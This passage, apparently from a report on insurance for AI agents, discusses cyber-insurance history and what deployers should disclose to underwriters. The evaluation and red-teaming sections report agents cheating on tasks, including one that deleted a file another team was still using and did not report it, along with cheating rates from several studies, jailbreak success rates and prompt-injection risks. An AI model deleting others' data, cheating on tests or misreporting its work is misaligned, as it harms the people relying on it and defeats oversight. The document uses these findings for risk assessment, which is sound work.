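| A flat rate that varied by broad hazard group | 4 |
| A base rate adjusted for standard factors such as industry and claims history | 11 |
| A base rate also adjusted for answers about security | 39 |

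Schwarcz and Wolff write that most cyber insurers simply price by revenue and sector. That is too strong as a description of the formulas, since more than half of them took security answers into account. However, the answers they used were often crude. Slides from a talk on the same research, *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, show how three parts of such formulas worked:

- **Size.** A company with assets of up to $100 million started from $5,000 for $1 million of cover. One with assets between $100 million and $250 million started from $7,000.
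- **Industry.** The insurer multiplied the premium by 0.85 for an accounting firm and by 1.20 for a healthcare provider.
- **Security.** A Californian insurer asked whether the applicant had a written security policy, and whether it reviewed the policy at least once a year. Two "yes" answers multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90, and two "no" answers by 1.10 to 1.20.

Suppose a company's premium is $20,000 before the security adjustment. With two "yes" answers it pays between $16,000 and $18,000, and with none it pays between $22,000 and $24,000. A company could therefore save up to a third of its premium by writing a policy and rereading it every year, even if its staff didn't follow it.

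The filings don't show what customers paid. They also leave out the rate schedules of insurers that sell outside the licensed market, where by some accounts much American cyber cover was sold. A study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen comes closer to actual practice. It uses data from one of the largest insurance brokers on American companies' cyber insurance between 2019 and 2022, together with the companies' past incidents and the security scores outside firms gave them. The broker had also surveyed companies about their security, which let Ning separate those that intended to apply for insurance from those that got it.

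Pain and Romanosky (2026) summarise the results in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the Geneva Association. Companies with more past incidents or worse outside security scores were more likely to buy insurance. Companies' assessments of their own security helped predict whether insurers accepted them, but the outside scores did not, nor did they have a meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers seemed to control their risk mainly by limiting the amount of cover, especially for large companies.

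This looks like adverse selection. Ning found no sign of moral hazard, as companies' security did not worsen after they bought insurance. But insurers may have had reasons to ignore the outside scores. Smaller insurers often lacked access to them, and the firms that produce them sometimes revise a score after an incident, which makes it look more predictive than it was.

### Whether better questions would have helped

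Unlike most insurers, the broker Marsh McLennan had both detailed answers and claims from the same companies. For *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), it matched its claims records with a self-assessment of hundreds of questions. It then gave each safeguard a "signal strength" based on how closely the safeguard was associated with a lower chance of an incident. The answers did contain useful information, at least when a form asked many more than the 26 questions typical in the regulatory filings.

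An underwriter may learn little from any one answer. In a later Marsh McLennan study, companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious one (Recamara, *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims*). If companies that don't rehearse have a 10% chance of a serious attack, those that do would have an 8.7% chance. Even that difference may overstate the benefit of rehearsing, because companies that rehearse are probably better run in other ways. An underwriter can use the answer as a sign of good management without knowing whether rehearsing itself reduces the risk, but a company deciding what to spend its money on needs to know.

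Marsh McLennan also stressed in a 2025 report that a company has to deploy a safeguard comprehensively, according to Insurance Portal, a Canadian trade publication. Three years earlier, an American company had lost its insurance because it had not done so.

### Travelers and the firewall

In March 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy. ICS's president, Dennis Espinoza, signed the application and a separate statement about multi-factor authentication (MFA). ICS stated that it used MFA for "administrative or privileged access", meaning access by people who can change how systems work. The policy began on 4 April.

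In May, ransomware hit ICS. Travelers investigated and found that ICS used MFA to protect only its firewall, which filters traffic between a company's network and the internet, and not its server or anything else. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, arguing that it would never have issued the policy had it known this, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

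ICS and Travelers soon settled. On 26 August they jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", Insurance Journal reported. ICS gave up cover for all past, present and future claims, including the ransomware attack, and each side paid its own legal costs. Because they settled, no judge decided what the question about MFA meant or whether Travelers should have asked for more detail.

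ICS may have thought its answer was true. Managing a firewall requires administrative access, so a company that uses MFA only on its firewall might believe that it uses MFA for administrative access. A request to list the systems where administrators could log in without MFA would have been much harder to misunderstand.

Travelers also had a reason to look more closely before it sold the policy. ICS had told it about an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, in which hackers got in with an administrator's username and password, which MFA is meant to prevent. ICS said it had improved its security since. Travelers found out where ICS used MFA only after the second attack, so ICS's disclosure about MFA helped it cancel the policy but not judge the risk beforehand.

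A breach in 2013 exposed the medical information of thousands of patients of the hospital network Cottage Health, which paid $4.125 million in 2014 to settle a class action. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, then sued to avoid paying. Columbia alleged that Cottage had wrongly stated that it replaced factory default settings, regularly checked and maintained its security patches, and vetted the safeguards of an outside supplier. Columbia argued that even a careless mistake was enough to void the policy.

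Unlike Travelers, Columbia also relied on an exclusion in its policy for losses arising from Cottage's failure "to continuously implement" the safeguards described in its application. Under such a clause, a company can lose cover for a loss even though every answer was true on the day it applied. If the online retailer told its insurer that staff review large refunds, and stopped the reviews three months later, an exclusion like Columbia's could apply.

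Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, warned that such terms encourage "post-loss underwriting", in which an insurer looks for wrong answers only after a claim. Covington's lawyers represent policyholders, so they have an interest in this view, but an insurer that can examine the answers after a loss does have less reason to pay for checks on every applicant beforehand.

Unlike the American dispute over MFA, the Schleswig case about the German timber wholesaler's unprotected server did end in a ruling on the answers.

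### Ransomware and what insurers changed

Ransomware exposed how little insurers had learned from their forms. Claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers had not seen it coming. Schwarcz and Wolff report that they doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Worldwide premium income rose from about $6.5 billion in 2021 to $13.9 billion in 2022, according to a public comment by FDD (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. (That figure reflects both higher prices and any growth in the amount of insurance sold.)

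Premium growth slowed to less than 4% in 2023, and in 2024 American cyber premiums fell by 7%. The number of American policies fell by only 0.03%, so the average premium per policy must have dropped by about 7%. Cheaper cover therefore explains the decline better than customers leaving, although FDD sees it as a sign that customers were finding the product unattractive.

Insurers began to insist on minimum safeguards, above all multi-factor authentication (MFA), which most required by the time Travelers sued ICS. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that an earlier requirement might have lessened the ransomware surge. They blame competition for the delay, because an underwriter has little power to demand better security when rivals are cutting prices.

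The requirements seem to have changed what companies buy. Pain and Romanosky cite a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos in which 76% of companies had invested more in security to apply for insurance. In a survey by another security company, Delinea, about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both companies sell such products, and neither figure shows that attacks became less common. Still, insurers make better use of an application form when they set minimum requirements than when they offer small discounts, because the applicant has to fix the problem to get any cover.

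Insurers also began to scan customers' systems from the outside. These automated scans can find unpatched software, signs of malware and open ports (points at which a computer accepts connections from the internet). Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands of organisations and found a statistically significant correlation between security incidents and data from Bitsight, which sells security ratings based on such scans. An insurer can repeat a scan during the policy and warn customers about what it finds. In March 2024, for example, insurers told policyholders about a flaw in Citrix software and how to patch it. But a scan reveals little about a company's internal settings or its plans for keeping the business running after an attack.

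In 2021 major insurers formed CyberAcuView, which combines their data and gives members an analysis of it. This was almost two decades after California's breach law, and ransomware losses had already begun. Shared data also matters to reinsurers, who need to agree with insurers about likely losses before they take on part of the risk. *The barriers to sustainable risk transfer in the cyber-insurance market* (2024), a paper summarised by InsuranceNewsNet, concluded that premiums rise and the market can offer less cover when insurers and reinsurers have different expectations.

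### The case that AI insurers will repeat the failure

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and reward customers who used them. Insurers could also update their demands every year, much faster than a regulator could. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this never really happened, and that AI insurers will fail for much the same reasons.

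Schwarcz and Wolff think data on AI harms is scarce because companies have little reason to publicise their failures, and that it goes out of date quickly. Assessing a company's AI safeguards takes technical expertise that most insurers don't have, and brokers and clients will press for short forms, as they did for cyber insurance. There is little agreement on which safeguards work. Many companies also depend on the same few models, so insurers will limit how much cover they sell in case one fault affects many customers. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to price AI cover mainly by company size and sector. This may keep insurers solvent, but it gives a company no reward for making its AI safer.

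Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study to show how poorly companies protect AI. In that study, 13% of surveyed companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. These figures might equally suggest that access controls are an obvious thing to ask about on a proposal form. Before using the answer to set prices, though, an insurer would need to know how many of the companies without a breach also lacked access controls.

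They also accept that cyber and AI risks differ. Most cyber losses come from attackers who adapt to new defences, while AI can cause losses by making mistakes, which should in theory be easier to predict. They think insurers may do well with frequent, visible accidents such as crashes of self-driving cars, but doubt this will hold for AI agents, which change too fast.

Schwarcz and Wolff mainly argue against the idea that liability and insurance will make AI safe. A duty to disclose has a more modest aim, since it could help an insurer decide which deployers to cover even if it did little to change their behaviour. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require companies to report AI harms, so they don't object to disclosure itself.

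### The case that coordination can prevent it

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is a detailed reply to this kind of pessimism. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, and three of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents. The company would benefit if insurers adopted the standards and tests the report recommends. The 37 authors also include Romanosky and people from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Trout is committed to everything in it.

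Trout and colleagues agree with much of the diagnosis. They describe cyber insurers as slow to share incident data, agree on minimum safeguards and adopt common policy wording. But they see these failures as choices. American competition law, for example, has exemptions that let insurers pool loss data, but insurers did not always use them. Reinsurers could also have refused to back insurers with lax standards.

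Trout and colleagues point to anaesthesia as a field where pooling claims data worked. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began to analyse confidential claims together and draw up safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and they note that many regard the project as a major cause.

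They give two reasons why sharing data should be easier for AI than it was for cyber. AI data loses its value within months, so an insurer gains less by keeping it secret. Much of it is also less sensitive. A model's hallucination rate, for example, doesn't help attackers or identify anyone.

Neither reason is entirely convincing. Data that goes out of date quickly is also worth less when pooled, so insurers may not bother to build a pool. As for sensitivity, companies hid cyber incidents largely because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity, and a retailer whose agent gave dangerous advice has the same fears. Some AI data could also help attackers. An attacker might want to know which classifiers, the filters that block harmful content, fail most often, though Trout and colleagues count these failure rates as harmless.

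Trout and colleagues make a stronger argument for technical testing. A cyber insurer with no claims history had to borrow figures from other kinds of insurance, but an AI insurer can have an agent tested on hundreds of realistic tasks before selling a policy, and count the failures. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to use such results alongside questionnaires. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability and age, and got very different results. The models' safeguards seemed to explain the difference, which an insurer could not have seen from the developers' revenue.

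Testing doesn't solve the commercial problem, however. It costs money and takes time, and customers may still prefer an insurer that doesn't ask for it. Even Trout and colleagues expect insurers to follow "competitive logic" by default, and stress that their hopes for the market are not a prediction. The two sides therefore largely agree on what insurers will do if left to themselves, but disagree about whether insurers can be persuaded to cooperate. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, responding to Schwarcz and Wolff, takes a similar position to Trout and colleagues and argues for "engagement and intervention".

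### Which lessons carry over to AI

Yes-or-no questions create almost the same problem when insuring AI agents. Suppose an insurer asks on its form whether a person reviews the agent's refunds. The retailer can truthfully answer "yes" if its staff review every refund above $500, even though a customer could persuade the agent to issue three refunds of $400. Like ICS, the retailer has the safeguard but not where it needs it. The insurer has to ask which actions the safeguard covers and how someone could get around it.

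Underwriters may also be too ready to accept reassuring answers. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of respondents to a Lloyd's market survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is suggestive, but the surveys covered different companies, and a business can manage AI adequately without a mature system.

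Outside scans carry over less well to AI. An insurer can send test questions to a retailer's public chatbot without anyone's help, which is more than it could do with a company's internal network. But it can't see from outside whether the chatbot can change customer records or who approves its refunds, and it can't see an internal agent at all, so it still depends on the retailer for these facts.

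Most cyber cover now comes in separate policies, so cyber underwriters can specialise. AI losses can fall under several types of policy, which Schwarcz and Wolff think will make it harder for insurers to build expertise. The retailer may also have to describe the same agent on several forms, each written by people who know only part of the risk.

AI insurers may also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. Cyber insurers paid heavily for ransomware, but they learned from the claims which safeguards to demand. Michael Phillips writes in an opinion piece, *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (2026), that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have used them. An insurer that excludes AI losses gets little claims data from which to learn what it should have asked.

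## Choosing what a deployer should disclose

An insurer could ask the online retailer hundreds of questions about its AI agent, but most of the answers would not affect whether the insurer sells a policy or what it charges. A fact is worth disclosing if it helps the insurer judge how often the agent will fail or how much a failure will cost, and the retailer can supply it at a reasonable cost. By that standard, the application forms some insurers were using in 2026 left out most of the facts worth disclosing.

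### What insurers ask now

Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Integrated Technology E&O and Cyber Risk Renewal Application* (2025), a form for technology companies, has two items on AI. Applicants estimate the percentage of their revenue from "Artificial Intelligence Software/Services". Those who want media or copyright cover and produce original content also answer yes or no to "does the Applicant utilize Generative AI in producing original content?" The form doesn't define either term, gives no period for the second question and has no space for naming a model.

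The retailer would enter 0% for AI revenue on this form, because it sells shoes. Its answer to the other question would depend on whether an agent's email to a customer counts as original content, whether a trial that ended last spring counts, and whether the retailer has to include its advertising agency's tools. The underwriter would not learn from either answer that the agent can issue refunds.

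The cyber insurer At-Bay's *Tech E&O Insurance Short Application* (2026) has a single tick box about AI, for applicants whose technology addresses a need for "AI (Artificial Intelligence) generated content". At-Bay's longer *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (2026) has 38 questions, none about AI. Yet in an optional question, At-Bay lists 17 products for connecting remotely to a company's network and invites applicants who use a different one to give its make and model. At-Bay presumably wants those names because some products are riskier than others, which is also true of AI models. At-Bay warns in both forms that any omission "shall be grounds for the rescission of any Policy issued".

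AmTrust's 2023 *Lawyers Professional Liability Application* has a box for law firms that let AI software draft documents, with the instruction "please attach description". The description could be useful, but AmTrust doesn't say what it should cover.

Lawyers who advise policyholders criticise such questions in Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. They recommend agreeing on a definition of AI with the insurer, attaching it to the form and dating every answer. This protects the applicant, but the insurer can't compare answers if each applicant negotiates its own definition.

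The broker Selorm Kofi Domeh says in Sellers' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that insurers in Britain have no consistent set of questions about AI use, so brokers have to volunteer what they judge to be material. Some professions face closer questioning. One law firm owner told the Law Society Gazette that they "couldn't believe the number of questions" about AI on their renewal form. When a New Zealand law firm visited its London insurers in 2025, all of them wanted to talk about AI. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *AI risks* (2025) reports that the insurers cared most about whether professionals check AI output and whether they put clients' confidential data into tools they don't control.

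Longer lists of suggested questions also have gaps. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* covers where a business uses AI, how it stores data and who reviews the output, but not the model version or test results. The *Artificial Intelligence Questionnaire* from Wisconsin's insurance regulator, OCI, has a separate entry for each AI tool, with its name, purpose, supplier, hosting and licence. An insurer using it would learn that the refund agent exists, but not what it can do.

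Insurers could avoid much of the trouble over definitions by asking what a system does. They could ask, "Which automated systems have sent messages to customers, changed records or moved money in the past 12 months without a person approving each action?" The retailer would have to list its agent whether or not it thought the agent was generative AI. It would also have to list the old program that emails receipts, but that entry would need only one line.

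*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has the fullest list, with more than 20 items. It is a good starting point, although Trout and colleagues don't rank the items or suggest which ones a small business could skip.

### Use and autonomy

The underwriter needs to know what job the agent does and whether it acts or only recommends. Autonomy mainly affects how often losses occur. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 3% of fraudulent refund requests. If an employee checks each approval and catches half the mistakes, 1.5% of fraudulent requests get through.

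Autonomy can also make a loss larger. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide for the insurer's customers, warns that an AI system may repeat one mistake across thousands of transactions before anyone notices. An employee who misreads a returns policy does less damage in the same time because they handle fewer transactions.

A short description of the process, including the share of refunds that nobody approved, would be enough evidence. Writing it for one agent might take an hour. A large company would first have to find all its AI, including tools that staff adopted without permission and features that suppliers added to existing software. If a supplier won't say whether its product uses AI, the lawyers writing for Law360 advise the applicant to state on the form that it asked and could not find out.

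The most misleading answer is probably "a person approves every refund", because an employee who approves 300 refunds an hour has 12 seconds for each. The insurer should therefore also ask how many decisions each reviewer handles an hour.

Trout and colleagues would also ask how open-ended the use is and how complex the transformation from inputs to outputs is. Two retailers with identical agents could easily give opposite answers to both questions. An underwriter would learn more from a list of the actions the agent can take.

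### Model name and version

Trout and colleagues include version control in their list of questions, but not which model the agent uses. Elsewhere, they want insurers to track how much of their business depends on the leading models. But an insurer that copied their list onto a form wouldn't collect the model names it needs to do this.

Models also differ greatly in how they fail. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

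A deployer that discloses only that it uses "Gemini" could have a model that cheats in 8% of runs or in 63%. Gray Swan gives a rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also vary between developers. Faisal reports 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

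Cheating is only one kind of failure. A model that rarely cheats may still invent facts, such as a returns policy that doesn't exist, so an underwriter shouldn't rank models by a single score.

Scores are also easy to misread, because a model with a worse score can make fewer mistakes. Suppose a test measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact, and leaves out the questions they answer correctly. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest gives false answers to 3% of all questions (0.05 × 0.60). A model that answers 60% correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest gets a better score, but gives false answers to 4% of all questions (0.40 × 0.10).

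Public scores don't describe a particular deployment. The tasks are different; Gray Swan's published example, for instance, didn't involve refund requests. The deployer's instructions also affect the results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest warnings, but four models cheated more when told not to. The model is also only one part of the agent. Trout and colleagues note that two systems built on the same model can fail in radically different ways, depending on their safeguards and the information they can look up.

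The model's name is still worth disclosing. It takes almost no effort to provide, and an invoice or configuration file can prove it. The underwriter can use it to identify which weaknesses to ask about and how many other customers share them. The insurer should also ask for the version and settings, and whether the supplier sends some requests to a cheaper model. But the insurer shouldn't set a price based only on the model's public score.

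### Tools and permissions

Permissions largely determine how bad a failure can get. Suppose the retailer's agent can refund up to $200 at a time, with no daily limit. An attacker who finds a way to trick it could do so once a minute for eight hours overnight and collect $96,000. A daily limit of $5,000 would reduce the loss to $5,000.

For data theft, the question is what the agent can read and where it can send it. Trout and colleagues mention a "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

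- taking in untrusted text
- reading private data
- communicating externally or making important internal changes

This resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers an agent that can change records without sending messages. The retailer's agent has all three abilities, so the retailer should disclose this and explain what stops a malicious message from exploiting them.

The best evidence of an agent's permissions is a list exported from the payment, order and email systems, because staff may remember a limit that nobody set. Exporting the list should take little work for one agent, but even an accurate list can understate what the agent can do. If the refund agent can't change a customer's bank details but can send the request to another agent that can, it effectively has that permission too.

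### Volume of use

An agent that rarely fails can still cause many losses if it has enough chances to fail. Insurers usually use revenue to estimate how much activity they are covering. Trout and colleagues would rather measure AI use directly, for example by counting requests to the model or the amount of text it processes. These measures are better than revenue but still crude, because an agent that writes long, friendly replies processes more text without issuing more refunds.

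Counting the events that can go wrong would be better than counting conversations. Suppose two retailers each have a million conversations a year, but one receives 2,000 fraudulent refund requests and the other 20,000. If both retailers' AI agents pay 3% of these requests, the first retailer pays 60 and the second pays 600.

Most deployers can get the number of conversations and refunds from their own records at little cost. The number of attempted frauds is harder to find, because the retailer knows only about those it detected. Last year's figures can also mislead if the business is growing quickly. Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp. asks for revenue in the previous, current and next financial years, and an insurer could do the same for the number of refunds.

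### Evaluation results

Trout and colleagues distinguish benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, from "performance evaluations", which test a particular system on the work it will do. They consider benchmarks useful for initial sorting but less useful for pricing a specific deployment. An insurer would therefore learn more from the retailer's own test, in which the agent paid 15 of 500 fraudulent requests, than from any public ranking.

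"Our agent passed 97% of tests" is not a usable disclosure, however. The insurer needs at least the details below.

| Detail | What the retailer could write | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | The live refund agent, with its model version, instructions, tools and limits | The retailer may have tested the model alone, or an older agent |
| Task sample | 500 requests based on last year's fraud cases | The requests may be unusually easy |
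| Number of trials | Each request once | The total may be a few requests repeated many times |
| Failures counted | Any payment on a false claim: 15 cases, the largest $180 | The retailer may have ignored partial refunds |
| Date | 2–6 November 2026 | The agent may have changed since |
| Tester | The retailer's engineers, with an outside firm rechecking 50 results | The people who built the agent may have marked their own work generously |
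| Known gaps | English only, one conversation per request, no attachments | The insurer may assume that the test covered everything |

The number of trials matters because small tests say little about rare failures. With 15 failures in 500 trials, the true failure rate is probably between about 1.8% and 4.9%, assuming the requests are representative. If an agent doesn't fail once in 20 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 14%. After 500 trials without a failure, the equivalent upper limit is 0.6%. (All three figures use 95% confidence.)

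The definition of failure can matter even more. In the Kouremetis study, models passed 41.5% of tasks under ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits of cybersecurity tests had found much less cheating. One by the US standards agency found it in 0.3% of the records examined. The audits covered different models and counted cheating differently, so an insurer could not draw reliable conclusions by comparing the percentages alone.

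An agent may also pass a test by using information it would not have in real life. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". For example, if the retailer labels its fake orders "fraud test" in the database, the agent can read the label and refuse the refund.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers a good model for stating known gaps. It defined cheating as leaving the task's permitted scope or taking a forbidden action, and used an AI monitor to look for it. It compared the monitor's findings with cheating that people had identified, and described its results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor could miss cases.

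Running 500 simulated conversations costs little, but writing realistic requests and judging the results could take staff several days. An insurer could spare small businesses this work by supplying a standard set of requests. It would have to keep them private, as Gray Swan does with its test items, so that deployers couldn't prepare their agents for those requests alone. For the same reason, a retailer that fixes its 15 failures should retest with new requests instead of the same 500.

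### Red-team findings

An ordinary evaluation estimates how often the agent fails in normal use, while red teaming shows what happens when someone tries to make it fail. The insurer should ask for the worst thing the red team achieved, how many attempts they made and what access they had. A report of "no serious findings" means little if one employee spent an hour on the testing.

A 2025 competition shows why the number of attempts matters. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts, according to Gray Swan (2025). If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers who learn from their failures may do better. Trout and colleagues also warn that a model that refuses a request at first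 may comply by the tenth message, so testers should try long conversations.

Red teaming seems unlikely to show the upper limit of a loss, although Trout and colleagues think it can. If testers get the agent to reveal 100 customers' addresses, the insurer knows the loss can be at least that bad, but an attacker might get 10,000. A permission limit that stops the agent from reading more than one customer's record is much better evidence of an upper limit.

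Good red teaming takes scarce expertise, so it is probably too expensive for a small company whose agent can do little harm. The findings could also help an attacker. The insurer usually needs to know what a weakness could lead to and whether the deployer has fixed it, not the exact wording of the attack that exposed it.

For companies with several connected agents, Trout and colleagues suggest "chaos testing", deliberately breaking one part to see whether the rest of the system handles the failure. The retailer could give its refund agent a corrupted order record and check whether the agent stops or passes the error on to the accounting system.

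### Safeguards and how often people override them

Safeguards can reduce the number and size of losses, but some are much more reliable than others. Many systems try to detect malicious instructions, and a creative attacker may get past them. Others separate the user's instructions from the data the agent reads, so that text in a customer's email cannot change what the agent does. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to price this difference, which requires applicants to explain how their protection works instead of ticking a box for "input filtering".

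They would also ask how often people override the agent. This figure is easy to collect if the retailer keeps records of its reviews, but hard to interpret. If reviewers reverse only 1% of refunds, the agent may be very accurate or the reviewers may be missing its mistakes. The retailer can test this by planting wrong refunds among the real ones. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the insurer knows that reviewers miss about 40% of errors of that kind.

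The retailer should separately disclose how often staff bypass a safeguard. Customer service managers might switch off the daily refund limit every December because it slows them down, leaving the agent without that limit when it is busiest.

### Incidents and near misses

Past failures are the most direct evidence of future ones, because they involved the deployed agent and its customers. At-Bay asks about cyber events, losses and claims of more than $10,000 in the past three years, as well as known facts that could reasonably lead to a claim. That threshold would exclude Air Canada's CAD 812 chatbot loss. It may suit cyber attacks, but a small AI error that affects one customer could later affect thousands.

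Near misses are useful for the same reason. If a reviewer stops an $8,000 refund at the last moment, the retailer loses no money and learns that the agent can propose such a refund. A useful record would give the date, the model version, the cause, the actual or possible loss and what the retailer changed. This takes little work if staff write the entry at the time, and much more if they have to reconstruct it before renewal.

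As with failed tests, a retailer that looks harder for incidents will have more to report. The insurer should therefore ask how each company finds its incidents and how many conversations it had, and should give credit for a report of no incidents only if the company was looking for them.

### Who is responsible

Trout and colleagues think that facts about the people who manage AI risk may be among the most valuable an underwriter can get. They would ask about those people's powers, track record and knowledge of AI, including whether they can explain the main safeguards. They don't offer evidence that the answers predict losses, and a broker could quickly coach a manager to recite a safeguard such as the rule of two.

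It would be more useful to ask who can switch the agent off, how quickly, and when they last practised. If the attacker in the refund example starts at midnight and the only person who can stop the agent arrives at eight, the retailer loses $96,000, compared with $6,000 if someone stops it after half an hour. The retailer could prove how quickly it can stop the agent with the record of a drill, which costs very little.

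The people who run the agent should also help complete the form. AIG required the person responsible for security to complete its supplementary ransomware form or help complete it. If an outside company handled security, the applicant had to check its answers with that company first.

Browne Jacobson suggest that insurers also ask about liability terms in the deployer's contracts with AI suppliers, because an insurer that pays a claim may want to recover the money from the supplier. They note that professional indemnity policies commonly exclude situations in which a contract has limited the right to recover. Most AI suppliers limit their liability, so a firm could lose cover by accepting a supplier's standard terms unless the insurer amends the policy.

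### The retailer's disclosure at three levels

The same form would not suit every deployer. The table shows what the retailer might disclose if it were a small shop, a large company, or a large company whose agent also answered questions about medicines for an online pharmacy.

| Item | Small shop | Large retailer | Online pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and autonomy | Answers customers and issues refunds alone | Issues refunds alone up to $500; staff approve the rest | Answers questions about medicines; a pharmacist approves advice on doses |
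| Model | Product and supplier, with the model if known | Model, version and settings | The same, plus any backup model |
| Tools and permissions | Limits of $50 a refund and $500 a day | Exported permissions and daily limits | The same, plus proof that the agent can't change prescriptions |
| Volume | Refunds last year | Refunds and detected frauds last year, with a forecast | Conversations about medicines, with the share about children |
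| Evaluation | Supplier's test summary, or "none" | A test of its own agent, with all seven details | Separate tests for each serious harm, by an outside tester |
| Red teaming | None | Worst result, number of attempts and testers' access | The same, by an outside team that includes a pharmacist |
| Safeguards | Who checks the refunds, and how often | Share of refunds reversed, bypasses and planted errors caught | The same for pharmacists' corrections |
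| Incidents | Any loss or serious complaint | Record of incidents and near misses | Every answer that could have injured someone, even if nobody was hurt |
| Responsibility | The owner | A manager who can stop the agent at any hour | The same, plus a named pharmacist |

The small shop's answers would fit on one page, because its limits make large refund losses unlikely. Those limits don't prevent defamation or a leak of customer data, so the insurer still needs to know what the agent can read and send. The amount of cover matters too. A broker told Sellers that one or two British insurers limit AI cover to around £250,000, and few customers would pay for outside testing to get so little cover.

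Insurers should choose the level of disclosure by what the agent can do rather than by the size of the company. A two-person business whose agent advises on doses belongs in the right-hand column, while a national chain could use the left-hand column for a chatbot that only quotes opening hours.

### A short list or a broad duty

If every applicant answers the same short list of questions, the insurer can compare them and later find out which answers predicted claims. Applicants also know when they have finished, and the insurer has fewer answers to dispute after a loss. This matters because Fenwick include application materials among the documents that may, in combination, narrow a policy's AI cover.

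The weakness of a list of questions is that whoever writes it has to predict what will go wrong. Someone writing an AI form in 2023 might have asked about false statements by chatbots but not about agents that delete other teams' files. A list may also miss facts peculiar to one deployer. Suppose the retailer's engineers know that the agent becomes much too generous whenever a customer mentions a bereavement. No insurer would think to ask about that, but a broad duty to disclose material facts would probably cover it.

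But a broad duty leaves each applicant to guess what an underwriter would want to know about a new technology. A large retailer can pay lawyers and engineers to work this out. A small shop is more likely to leave out something important, or to send the insurer everything it has. The insurer then has to compare a two-paragraph description from one applicant with 200 pages of logs from another. The brokers' experience in Britain suggests that a broad duty alone has not produced consistent information about AI.

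Most deployers would do better with a short list of questions that ends with an open one: "Do you know of any failure, warning or concern about this system that your other answers do not reveal?" The retailer would have to mention the bereavement problem, but it would not have to think of every fact that might interest an underwriter. The insurer should agree that honest and complete answers satisfy the duty to disclose facts about AI. Otherwise, a British deployer would have to answer the questions and still work out what else the law required it to disclose.

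The case for a broader duty is stronger for the online pharmacy, because one failure could kill someone, each system is unusual, and the company can afford expert help. The insurer should still ask the fixed questions, and it should also expect a full account of how the agent could injure a patient and why the company believes its safeguards would prevent that.

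## Getting information from the companies that build the models

The retailer can answer most of an insurer's questions from its own records. But it may not know why the model inside its agent accepts some false refund claims, whether the same claims have fooled other companies' agents, or whether the developer will replace the model in the spring. The developer may know all of this, but it isn't a party to the retailer's policy, so it has no duty under insurance law to tell the insurer anything.

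The *Insurance Act 2015* requires the retailer to make a reasonable search, but that narrows this gap only a little because the developer is free to refuse the retailer's request.

### What developers know

Developers test their models before release and publish only some of the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told prospective investors it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if evaluations or monitoring show that more testing is needed. The retailer can infer that its model was good enough to release, but not how far it exceeded that standard.

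Developers also hear about failures from many deployers. Suppose 40 businesses tell a developer that its model approves refunds when a customer pastes in a forged email from a manager. The developer can see a pattern in what a retailer that has seen it only once may dismiss as a fluke.

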